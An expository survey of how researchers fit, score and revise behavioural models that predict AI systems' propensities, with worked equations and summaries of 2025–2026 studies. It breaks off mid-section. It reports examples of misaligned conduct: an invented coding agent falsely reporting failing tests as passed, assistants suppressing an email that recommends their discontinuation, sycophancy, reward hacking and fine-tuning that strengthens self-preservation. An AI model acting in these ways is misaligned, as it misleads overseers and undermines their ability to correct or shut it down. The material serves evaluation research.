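# Revising a behavioural model of an AI system when held-out and out-of-distribution tests contradict it

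## What a behavioural model predicts and how it is tested

A behavioural model of an AI system is an explicit account, usually an equation with fitted numbers, that uses features of a situation to predict what the system will do. Researchers fit the behavioural model to evaluation results. They repeatedly put a language model, or an agent built on one, into a constructed situation, record what it does, and look for the features that make a given action more or less likely. They then use the behavioural model to predict what the system will do in situations nobody has tested. When those predictions fail, researchers have to find out whether the failure is real, which part of the behavioural model is wrong, and how to change it to improve later predictions. Statisticians and philosophers of science have long worked on this problem, but most of the work on AI systems dates from 2025 and 2026.

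In this field, "model" can mean either the AI system or a behavioural model, which is an account of how that system acts. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) uses "behaviour" to mean the patterns of action that arise from an agent's interaction with its surroundings. Its example is two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Both would get the same outcome score, although the difference in their methods matters to the people involved.

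Researchers are often interested in an AI system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) describes an AI system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the best allocation but still produce worse ones because it favours people of a certain age or gender. To measure a propensity, researchers build environments, which are constructed scenarios such as an office inbox or a code repository, and run the AI system many times in each. Within an environment, they vary factors, which are the features of the situation included in the behavioural model, such as a deadline or a conflict of goals.

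### Regression on factors

The simplest behavioural model gives each factor a weight and adds the weights up. The outcome is usually a yes or a no, so the quantity to predict is a probability, and a plain sum of weights could go above 1 or below 0. The logistic equation avoids this by adding up log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. They can take any value, and 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. The equation reads

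log-odds = b + w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

Here b, the intercept, is the log-odds when every factor is absent, and each w is the weight of one factor F. A second formula turns the result back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A coding agent writes software, runs the tests and reports the results. Sometimes it reports a failing test as passed. Researchers study this in three environments, vary two factors, and obtain

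log-odds = −3.0 + 1.5 D + 1.0 G

D is 1 when the instructions stress a deadline, G is 1 when they give the agent a strong goal, and each is 0 otherwise. The equation predicts a rate of false reports for each of the four combinations of D and G.

| Condition | Log-odds | Odds | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 | 0.050 | 4.7% |
| Deadline only | −3.0 + 1.5 = −1.5 | 0.223 | 18.2% |
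| Strong goal only | −3.0 + 1.0 = −2.0 | 0.135 | 11.9% |
| Both | −3.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = −0.5 | 0.607 | 37.8% |

Each weight corresponds to a fixed multiplier on the odds. The deadline multiplies the odds of a false report by e^1.5, about 4.5, whether or not the agent also has a strong goal. Its effect in percentage points varies, adding 13.5 points without the goal and about 26 with it. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) use an equation of this type in *Propensity Inference*, the UK AI Security Institute's propensity study. They prefer odds because a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds.

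The equation for the coding agent makes two assumptions that are easy to overlook, and either could be false. It has no interaction term, so the deadline must have the same effect on the odds with the goal as without it. It also has a single intercept, so the three environments must share one baseline.

Factors can also be graded. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes two options by four graded attributes each and predicts which one a language model will choose. The paper treats good prediction of held-out choices as a sign of stable priorities, and it uses "belief" in a deliberately weak sense.

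### Hidden variables

A hidden variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from many responses. The idea comes from educational testing, where item response theory treats a pupil's ability as a hidden number θ and gives each question a difficulty b. The probability of a right answer is then

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the logistic function that turned log-odds into probabilities above, and a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability always helps.

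A stronger propensity does not always help, since an adviser can be too reckless or too timid. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question two limits instead of one difficulty, and an AI system is likely to succeed when its propensity lies in the band between them. They multiply a curve that rises at the lower limit by one that falls at the upper limit, then rescale the product so that it equals 1 in the middle of the band and stays close to 0.5 at either end. In their example, an AI system that prefers red must choose the pot containing more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red makes it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The first question has a narrow band and the second a wide one, but an AI system that prefers blue gets both right.

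Once researchers have estimated the hidden number θ from one set of questions, they can use it to predict answers on any other set whose limits they know. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses the same method for belief, inferring one degree of belief per case and predicting a range of answers from it.

The drawback is that the predictions depend on the limits, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a language model, set using a written scale. A wrong limit gives a wrong prediction even if θ is right. The accuracy of the limits is therefore an auxiliary assumption, meaning something a prediction relies on besides the behavioural model itself. Regressions have auxiliary assumptions too. In the coding example, a grader must read each report and decide whether it was false, and the predicted 18.2% applies to the recorded rate only if the grader is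 accurate.

### Theories in words

A theory stated in words usually describes a mechanism without specifying the size of its effect. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) suggests "implicit personalization" as one potential explanation of why language models change their choices with the context. On this account, they infer the user's beliefs and preferences from the context and decide accordingly. If this is right, a model given the same choice problem should choose more cautiously after a conversation with a cautious user than after one with a gambler. The theory predicts the direction of this difference, but researchers have to add numbers to it to predict the size.

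Many theories of this sort come from the study of people. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* warns that when a language model and a person make the same choices, this does not by itself show that they share a mechanism. A borrowed theory may therefore predict well for the wrong reason, and this would probably become apparent only in cases where the two mechanisms produce different choices.

Scoring a theory stated in words requires a forecaster to make predictions with it. *Predictive Credit* (2026) compares forecasts of the same experiment with and without a written explanation, and counts the gain in accuracy as the explanation's contribution. The comparison is necessary because a knowledgeable forecaster may do well without an explanation. Another problem is leakage, where an explanation gives away the answer. Earlier work on explanations of AI outputs, which *Predictive Credit* reviews, already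 adjusted for leakage.

A researcher can also train a classifier to predict an AI system's successes and failures without explaining why they occur. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that earlier predictors of this type, known as assessors, relied on features that are difficult to interpret and typically extrapolated poorly to new kinds of data. The difficulty of interpretation may be the more serious problem for revision. When an equation with named factors fails, a researcher can ask which weight is wrong or which factor is missing, but they can't do this with a classifier whose features are uninterpretable.

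### Why prediction is the standard

Researchers choose a behavioural model's factors and weights after seeing the data, so a good fit to those data is weak evidence that the model is right. A good prediction of behaviour they had not seen is stronger evidence, and it is closer to what users need. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) bases trust in an AI system on the user's ability to forecast how it will behave on future inputs and observes that machine-learning researchers already judge explanations by the forecasts they enable.

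In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan proposes a procedure called a prediction evaluation. An administrator runs an initial set of evaluations on an AI system and gives the results to an actor, such as the company that built the system. The actor predicts the results of a separate set of test evaluations without running them. A judge then runs the tests and grades the predictions. In Chan's main example, the actor is a developer seeking a licence, and the administrator is a regulator who asks for a yes-or-no prediction on each task. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the developer does not understand how its evaluation results generalise, and the regulator could then ask for more evaluations or block release.

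The actor must not be able to run the tests in secret, so Chan proposes a monitored setting and limits on time, computing power and access to the AI system. He also wants to compare the actor's predictions with a baseline, which could be a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the system's size and the computing power used to train it. An actor who predicts worse than that group has probably not learned much from the evaluations.

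Chan is unsure whether predicting evaluation results is worth the effort, because a developer who doubts that its results generalise could run a wider range of evaluations instead. That is a fair point when the range of situations is small. But deployment contains more variety than anyone can test in advance, as Chan notes, and only an account of how behaviour generalises can cover the rest. It is harder to dismiss his other worry, that comparing forecasters reveals little if nobody can predict evaluation results well.

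Chan's actor may use any method, including intuition. A behavioural model restricts the method to an equation, which gives the same forecast whoever applies it once the weights are fixed. Olli Järviniemi, first author of *Propensity Inference*, wants research on propensities to measure its success by how accurately it predicts behaviour in held-out environments. He hopes this would make the field's progress measurable and require forecasts from theories about AI motivation that are now hard to test.

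### Scores

A residual is the difference between what researchers observed and what a behavioural model predicted. If the equation gives 18.2% and the agent files false reports in 25% of runs, the residual is 6.8 percentage points. Several scores summarise residuals or related errors over many cases, and the same set of predictions can do well on one score and poorly on another.

**Log loss** is the negative logarithm of the probability that the behavioural model assigned to what happened, averaged over runs, and lower is better. A predicted 4.7% chance that the agent will not report honestly gives a loss of 0.05 if it does and 3.05 if it does not, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss than confident correct predictions.

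**Calibration** is agreement between predicted and observed rates. If the predictions add up to 20 false reports and 30 occur, the ratio of observed to expected is 1.5 and the behavioural model predicts too few. A finer check fits a line relating observed log-odds to predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0.5 means the true log-odds vary only half as much as the predicted log-odds.

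**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the behavioural model ranks runs by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen run with a false report than to a randomly chosen run without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 0.8 means the model ranks four in five such pairs correctly, and 1 is perfect.

**R squared** compares the squared errors of the predictions with those from always predicting the average observed rate. Suppose four conditions have observed rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. If each prediction is off by 5 percentage points, R squared is 0.8. If each is off by 15, R squared is −0.8, and the negative sign means that predicting the average would have been more accurate.

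**Rank correlation**, usually Spearman's, measures only how well the predicted order matches the observed order, on a scale from −1 to 1. A prediction that swaps only the middle two of four conditions scores 0.8.

AUROC and calibration are the two measures that most often give conflicting results in practice. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, an equation that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. When tested on 894 women recruited after it was developed, ADNEX had a high AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make them useless for deciding on surgery without changing the AUROC.

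For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues consider proper scores important. A score is proper if no set of probabilities does better on average than the correct one. Log loss is strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score. Accuracy, the share of cases on the right side of a cut-off, often isn't proper, and it is particularly misleading when the behaviour is rare. If the coding agent files a false report in 5% of runs, a rule that predicts it never does so is 95% accurate.

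A very low R squared can reflect a lack of variation to explain, so it should be reported with the size of the residuals. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) tested predictions of how often fine-tuned language models give unsafe responses in new domains. The median R squared on held-out AI systems was 0.67, but 7 of the 50 scores were negative, and the paper notes that scores can drop especially far when the observed rates hardly vary. For example, if the four conditions above had rates of 24, 25, 25 and 26%, the same misses of 5 points would give an R squared of −49.

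### Distance from the fitted data

A held-out test uses cases that researchers drew from the same source as the fitted data but did not use for fitting. An out-of-distribution test uses kinds of cases that the fitted data did not contain. Medical statisticians similarly distinguish internal validation, on the same population, from external validation, on patients from another place, period or setting. A finer division is useful for AI systems, with tests ordered roughly by how far their cases are from the fitted data.

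| What is new | For the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Runs | The same prompts in the same three environments, run again |
| Items | Another failing test in the same code |
| Framings | The same deadline in different words |
| Environments | A fourth scenario with other code and other tools |
| Domains | Reports on laboratory measurements in place of software tests |
| AI systems | A different coding agent |
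| Real deployment | The agent's daily work for its users |

Tests on new runs and new items are normally held-out tests, and everything from new framings onwards is out of distribution. The order is only a guide, because a change of wording can matter more than a change of scenario, and it is not obvious whether a new agent in an old environment is further from the fitting data than an old agent in a new domain. A test of either kind is fresh if its data played no part in fitting the behavioural model, diagnosing its faults or choosing a revision. Even a test in a distant domain stops being fresh once someone uses its results to adjust a weight in the model.

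The kind of shift also matters. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) distinguishes covariate shift, label shift and full shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of situations changes, but the AI system responds to each situation as before. If stressed deadlines become more common, a correct equation will still give correct rates. Under label shift, the situations stay the same but the responses change, for instance because the developer has retrained the system, so an equation that used to be correct will fail. Full shift combines the two. The review also notes that success within the original distribution has often been a poor indicator of success on harder forms of generalisation.

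*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues that an AI system's observed behaviour in one domain may not determine its behaviour outside that domain, because more than one internal model of the world can be compatible with the same observations. For example, a shopping agent might always buy the cheaper of two products, in data where the cheaper product always comes first on the page. One behavioural model could attribute its choices to price and another to position. Both make the same predictions for every held-out case, so no number of new runs or items would separate them while the cheaper product still comes first. If the order is reversed, they make opposite predictions. According to the paper, an observer can still guarantee in some circumstances that there is at least one decision the AI system will not take.

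Tests of the more distant kinds of shift usually hold out one whole group at a time. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) does this with environments, though it studies the effects of changes to AI training rather than the behaviour of AI systems. It predicts the gains from 71 changes in one training environment using records from four others. When the records came from the environment under test, forecasting from the most similar past records beat a language model without records in four of five environments. When the records came from other environments, the same method did worse than that language model in all five. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues hold out one of six benchmarks at a time, which is closer to a new domain. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* holds out one AI system at a time or, in a stricter version, a whole family of systems, counting the two sizes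 of Qwen2.5 as one family. The stricter version makes sense because closely related systems in the fitted data could make prediction look easier than it is.

Many regressions have a separate intercept for each environment, so they have no intercept for a new one. Such a regression can predict how much a deadline will multiply the odds of a false report, but it cannot predict the rate of false reports without some data from the new environment or an assumption about its baseline.

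Real deployment is at the far end of the range of tests. For OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took recent conversations with an older AI system, removed the older system's last response and had the new system write a replacement. They used the results to predict how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur after the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, registered the predictions in advance, and later compared them with real traffic. They scored whether each behaviour became more or less frequent than before separately from its rate. Across this release and earlier ones, for which they made the predictions retrospectively, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically have been estimated as 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were around tenfold.

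These forecasts come from rerunning the AI system, not from an equation with factors, so they do not test a behavioural model. They do show some of what a test against deployment requires. The behaviour must be frequent enough to count, and this method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The test must also handle changes in what users ask once a new system is available, which are a common form of covariate shift. OpenAI found that a large part of the error, especially in the worst cases, came from imperfections in the simulation.

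## How well fitted models predict new situations

Few studies test a behavioural model on situations unlike those in the data it was fitted to. Of those that do, some reword the task, some move it to a new domain or environment, and some replace or retrain the AI system. The size of the model's prediction error depends heavily on which of these changes.

### New framings and new domains

Some of the highest scores come from Smolin and Wilder, who predicted the answers of nine language models in three domains, with 500 cases each, from one hidden number per case, the degree of belief z. In the first domain, the language model reads a patient's profile and decides whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of a Werewolf game, in which players try to identify hidden enemies, and decides whether to vote out a given player. In the third, it reads the materials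 from a social science experiment and makes decisions that depend on which of two conditions will have the higher average outcome.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a point on a verbal scale. The other 13 asked for a decision, and 12 of these stated a rule as a threshold (screen if the probability is at least 20%), a comparison of errors (a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm) or a bet (gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not). An agent that maximises expected value should act at the same degree of belief in all three framings.

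In the easiest test, the researchers fitted a separate equation to each prompt. For new cases, they then inferred z from a system's probability answers and predicted its decisions, or did the reverse. For the most capable language models, R squared was between 0.6 and 0.9. To predict a framing absent from the fitted data, they needed an equation with no numbers specific to a prompt:

log-odds of acting = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

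Here τ is the threshold that the rule implies, and α and β are the same for every framing. The researchers fitted this equation on two framings and tested it on the third, did the same with the three domains, and then changed framing and domain together. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and R squared was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in all these tests. For the less capable models, the predictions were significantly less accurate than in the easier test.

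This may be because weaker language models, judging by their fitted thresholds, often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold rule. An equation with a shared α cannot represent that difference. In an invented example, α is 0, β is 3, the degree of belief is 30% and the rule implies a threshold of 20%. The equation predicts that the system will act 83% of the time. If the system treats bets as though the threshold were 40%, it will accept this one only 21% of the time. Acceptance still rises with belief, so the equation could rank the bets at these odds correctly while predicting the wrong acceptance rates.

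The forecasts for a new domain used a lot of data from that domain, so the strong results need some qualification. To find z for a new patient or a new game, the researchers used the language model's answers to other prompts about the same case. They carried over only the link between belief and action from the old domains. A forecaster who had only the patient's profile would also have to predict the belief. When the researchers inferred z from the three probability answers alone, R squared fell for predictions from other domains to Werewolf.

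A model's beliefs about a case can also differ between runs. In another experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about a case five separate times and gave a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers from one run therefore still helped predict decisions in another, but usually less well than answers from the same run did.

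### New environments

Järviniemi and colleagues studied agents in richer scenarios, without a measurement of belief. In each of their 11 environments, a language model can engage in unsanctioned behaviour, meaning an action that humans would disapprove of. For instance, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models while varying 12 factors independently.

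Six of the factors are classed as strategic because theories of goal-directed behaviour predict that they matter. Two concern goals: whether the AI system has a stated goal, and whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want. The others are threats to the system, human oversight of its actions, the effectiveness of the unsanctioned action and the privacy of the system's reasoning. The non-strategic factors include instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material and the date.

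To see whether effects held across environments, the researchers fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 pairs of language model and environment. They compared the sign of each statistically clear effect with the direction they expected. When goal instructions and goal conflicts had a clear effect, they raised unsanctioned behaviour, as expected, in 92% of cases. Instructions in the system prompt also had the expected effect fairly consistently. Threats and claims about private reasoning were less reliable, while oversight and efficacy were weaker still and had a clear effect less often.

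The weak result for efficacy is hard to interpret. The researchers take it as some evidence that language models respond more to prominent features of a story than to the consequences of their actions. But they also think they made efficacy less conspicuous than the goal conflicts, which often filled several paragraphs. In one environment, the only sign that withholding an email would achieve nothing was a calendar entry for a meeting later that day. An AI system that overlooked the entry could not have responded to it, even if consequences usually affected its behaviour.

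An effect can keep the same direction across environments while its size changes. In one environment, a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 systems practically always complied when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often held the email back and asked for clarification, which the researchers counted as unsanctioned. The researchers repeated their analysis without this environment and three others where the behaviour could have an innocent explanation. The directions of the effects hardly changed, but the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller for the more capable half of the language models. A forecaster who used the weights fitted to all 11 environments would therefore have overestimated these effects in the remaining seven.

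Some factors affected different developers' models in different directions. Irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's language models, decreased it in Meta's, had almost no effect on Google's and gave mixed results for OpenAI's. A weight averaged over developers would describe few of them.

Baselines varied even more. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the unsanctioned action in 89% of runs in one version of an office-email scenario and in none of 1,448 runs in another. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 7,107 of 7,118 runs in one environment and in none of 3,538 in another. The pooled regressions therefore have a separate intercept for every pair of language model and environment. The average of the 11 baselines would be a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers tuned the environments until unsanctioned behaviour appeared.

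The equation missed much of the predictable behaviour even without a distribution shift. For a selection of pairs, the researchers reran the same settings 29 more times to estimate how much of the behaviour any function of those settings could predict. A regression with extra factors specific to each environment captured about half of this predictable part on average, and the 12 standard factors often captured much less. These figures describe fit, since the study did not fit the equation on ten environments and predict the eleventh. Its evidence on transfer is the consistency of the effects.

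### New benchmarks

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues held out whole benchmarks, and some of their features improved predictions only in that test. Twelve language models answered questions from six existing benchmarks, including law-school admission and civil-service examinations. The assessors were random forests that predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly. One assessor used ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities. The other also used ratings for three propensities: extraversion, risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one does not know about.

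When the training data included other questions from all six benchmarks, the propensity ratings raised AUROC by only 0.0015, which could be due to chance. When the researchers left each benchmark out of the training data in turn, the gain was 0.019, which is still small: about two more correctly ranked pairs in every hundred. The gain was positive for 10 of the 12 language models.

The difference between the two tests matters more than the size of the gain. Selecting features by held-out score would have meant dropping the propensity ratings as useless. One possible explanation is that ability ratings help an assessor recognise familiar benchmarks, each with its own success rate, and that this no longer works on a new benchmark. Propensity ratings also helped in an ordinary held-out test on a separate set of 360 questions, where they raised average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69. Half of these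 questions had no answer in the text supplied, which makes ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, directly relevant.

### The same game in other words

A well-fitted equation can fail when only the description of the situation changes. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open-weight language models play a version of the dictator game. Player A offers player B a share p of a pot of money. If B accepts, they divide it that way, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A purely selfish player A would offer nothing, but most of the models made offers much closer to half.

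The economists explained the offers with a standard equation for inequality aversion:

value of an offer = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share A keeps. The second is a penalty for keeping more than half, and the third for giving more than half away. When A offers less than half, giving one more percentage point lowers A's share by one point and the inequality by two, and that reduction in inequality is worth 2α. Under the equation, A's best offer is therefore an equal split if α is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Of the nine language models with usable estimates, eight had an α between about 1.5 and 3.7, and Llama 4 Maverick had one of about 0.17. A meta-analysis of experiments with people estimated α at about 0.42.

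Changing the size of the pot barely changed the offers, which Cook and colleagues count as evidence of consistent preferences. Offers did change with the role. Llama 4 Scout recommended an offer of about 1% when the prompt asked it to advise player A, but offered about 45% when it played as A. Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as currency trading, in which a trader chooses what discount to offer a buyer and receives the full price if the buyer refuses. The payoffs have the same structure, so an α above 0.5 still implies an even division. Offers generally moved towards zero, and those from both Llama 4 systems fell to exactly zero.

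One could argue that the disguised game poses a different decision. Few people would call a trader unfair for refusing to give a bank a discount, and even a person who shares a windfall equally might refuse. On that view, the inequality aversion is real and the equation lacks a factor for social distance. The AI systems' written reasoning suggests that the disguise may instead have worked partly by steering them away from what they knew of the academic literature on such games. In that case, α partly measured their recall of published results. Under either explanation, a forecaster using the fitted equation would have been wrong. But the economists found their disguises through substantial trial and error, so the result shows that rewording can make the equation fail, not how often an ordinary rewording would.

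The size of the stakes can also change how a language model responds to instructions. *More at Stake* (2026) studied five language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When no payoff was above 1, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative. A behavioural model of either one, fitted at one scale, would therefore give the instruction a weight with the wrong sign at the other.

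### Other AI systems

One way to predict how a new AI system will behave is to collect a little data from it first. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier systems in game-theoretic scenarios. Their prediction method needs only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios and reached an average R squared of 0.51 on held-out behaviour, with a maximum of 0.70. Some calibration is probably unavoidable, since identical instructions to be "rational" had opposite effects in different model families. All the decisions come from strategic games, so the score doesn't show how well the method would predict behaviour in other settings, such as an agent writing code.

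Another way to make predictions about a new system is to assume that it will behave like the others. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared this method with 14 others on nine behavioural evaluations, using 12 entries from six laboratories (some were the same system with and without reasoning). Each evaluation measures a rate under many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the language model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. A method scores well if its predictions correlate with the measured rates across conditions.

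| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The system's own forecast, from a description | 0.04 |
| The system's behaviour in newly written scenarios of the same kind | 0.14 |
| The system's own forecast, with its record on other conditions | 0.19 |
| The system's own forecast, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The system's forecast for "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
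| Average measured behaviour of the other systems | 0.53 |

A language model's statements about itself thus predicted its behaviour no better than its statements about AI agents in general, and both were much less accurate than the average behaviour of other systems. Self-reports also understated harmful behaviour. The comparison is uneven because the average requires someone to have run the other systems under the same conditions. It can therefore help predict how a new system will behave in a situation where others have been tested, but not in one where no system has been.

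The low score for newly written scenarios is perhaps the most worrying for behavioural models. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios from a description of the evaluation, then measured how the system under test behaved in them. Although the system was the same and the behaviour was nominally the same, the rates in the new scenarios were poor predictors of the rates in the original ones. Giving the scenario writer the exact test questions did not help. Agentic misalignment was an exception, with a correlation of 0.56.

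The average of other systems also predicted some behaviours much better than others, with a correlation of 0.89 for reward hacking and 0.83 for capability, but 0.31 for demographic bias and −0.09 for one of the two evaluations of agents' compliance with policies. To measure how much of a system's behaviour is specific to it, the researchers estimated a noise ceiling c, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measured rates. If the average of the other systems has correlation r, the share specific to the system is 1 − (r/c)². For example, an r of 0.6 and a c of 0.9 give a share of 56%. The estimates ranged from about 4% for capability to about 97% for the agentic policy evaluations, though they depend on which systems are in the comparison.

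### Retrained systems

An AI system can also change after researchers have fitted a behavioural model to it. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured how strengthening one of a system's traits affects its others. They tested 24 traits, such as cooperation, risk affinity and power-seeking, in three language models, which were Nemotron-3-Super-120B, Qwen3.5-9B and the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. They strengthened each trait by up to four methods. Two changed only the prompt, by adding an instruction or a few examples. The other two retrained the system, by fine-tuning it on 50 demonstrations or by reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward.

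Effects on other traits were typically about a quarter as large as the effect on the intended trait, and some were unwelcome. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three language models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning them to claim sentience strengthened self-preservation even more.

The researchers then looked for ways to predict the side effects of fine-tuning. The figures below are rank correlations between the predicted and observed side effects.

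| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other language models | 0.71 |
| An instruction to show the trait, on the same system | 0.58 |
| The average side effect of training other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The effect in the opposite direction, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

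The third row is informative because its forecast ignores which trait the training targeted. In Qwen3.5-9B, these general shifts pointed strongly towards the base version, as if almost any fine-tuning undid part of the system's earlier training. The top score may be partly due to the choice of language models, since two of the three are versions of one system. Hunter and colleagues also used a single random seed for each run.

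Predictors that did well for one method of changing a trait could do badly for another. The opposite-direction effect was nearly useless as a predictor for fine-tuning but had a correlation of 0.56 for reinforcement learning. A few examples in the prompt predicted the side effects of fine-tuning well in the base version of Qwen (0.67) but poorly in the finished one (0.16). The experiment measures average levels of traits, which correspond roughly to the intercept of a regression, so it doesn't show whether training also changes how strongly a system responds to a deadline or a threat.

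### Why a score for one shift says little about another

The scores are not on a common scale. An average correlation of 0.53 across conditions is a weaker result than an average R squared of 0.51, although the number is slightly higher. R squared can never be higher than the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.53 allows an R squared of at most 0.28, and an R squared of 0.51 requires a correlation of at least 0.71. A rank correlation cannot be converted this way.

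The studies also gave the forecaster different information about the new situation, which probably matters as much as the choice of score.

| Study | What was new | What the forecaster still had |
|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Framing, domain or both | The system's other answers about each case |
| Romero-Alvarado and colleagues | Benchmark | Ratings of what each question demands |
| Cuhel and colleagues | Held-out behaviour in strategic games | 5 to 10 calibration scenarios |
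| Blandfort and Pawar, best method | AI system | Other systems' rates under the same conditions |
| Hunter and colleagues, best method | AI system under a known form of training | The results of that training on other systems |

A fitted model can score high in the first row and still score low on a test that gives it no answers from the new cases. The last two rows require data from the new situation itself, and only the AI system is unfamiliar in them.

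Different shifts can also change different parts of an equation. The invented equation for the coding agent, with an intercept of −3.0 and a deadline weight of 1.5, gives a false-report rate of 18.2% under a deadline. Suppose a new environment lowers the intercept to −5.0 but doesn't change the deadline weight. The rate under a deadline falls to 2.9%. A different agent in an old environment could have the same 2.9% rate with an intercept of −3.0 and a deadline weight of −0.5. The deadline raises the odds of a false report in the first case and lowers them in the second. Testing only the old agent in new environments, even with perfect results, could not have revealed that another agent responds to deadlines in the opposite way.

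Across these studies, the direction of an effect or the order of the cases often stayed the same when a shift changed the size of the effect or the overall rate. The effect of goal conflict kept its sign across environments, but its weight depended on which environments were in the data. Weaker language models still acted more often as their belief rose, but their thresholds shifted. The serious exceptions were selfish personas, irrelevant material and instructions to be rational, whose effects could all change sign depending on the AI system or the stakes.

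The studies disagree about whether more capable AI systems are easier to predict. Smolin and Wilder found them much easier to predict in single decisions with an explicit rule. In the agent scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, the estimated response to goals depended more on four of the environments for more capable systems than for less capable ones. In the evaluations of Blandfort and Pawar, frontier systems were better than smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants in general behave, but not detectably better at identifying their own tendencies. A plausible explanation is that capable systems follow stated rules more exactly, which makes them predictable wherever the prompt supplies a rule. Many of the agent scenarios leave the system to weigh conflicting instructions, and there greater capability may help a forecaster much less.

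## Checking that the test contradicts the model

Suppose researchers test the equation for the coding agent in a fourth environment, X, which they did not use for fitting. They run the agent 200 times in each condition and count the false reports.

| Condition | Expected | Observed | Standard deviation | Miss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9.5 | 8 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Deadline only | 36.5 | 10 | 5.5 | −4.9 |
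| Strong goal only | 23.8 | 22 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| Both | 75.5 | 26 | 6.9 | −7.2 |

The standard deviation is the typical distance between a count and its expected value when chance is the only source of error. For n independent runs with probability p, it is √(np(1 − p)). In the deadline-only condition, this is √(200 × 0.182 × 0.818), or about 5.46. The count falls short by 26.5, which is 4.9 standard deviations. With both factors present, the shortfall is 7.2 standard deviations. The two conditions without a deadline miss by about half a standard deviation, which is common by chance. The equation looks wrong about deadlines in X, but something else could have produced the same counts.

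### What a failed prediction refutes

The prediction that a grader will record 36 or 37 false reports relies on auxiliary assumptions as well as the equation, for example that the grader is accurate and that the agent read the deadline. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in physics in the early twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he held that physicists always test a group of hypotheses together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is false, but not which one. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge, and it is now known as the Duhem–Quine problem.

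The psychologist Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, wrote out the logic for psychological experiments. With the notation slightly simplified, it is

T and A₁ and A₂ and C and E → prediction

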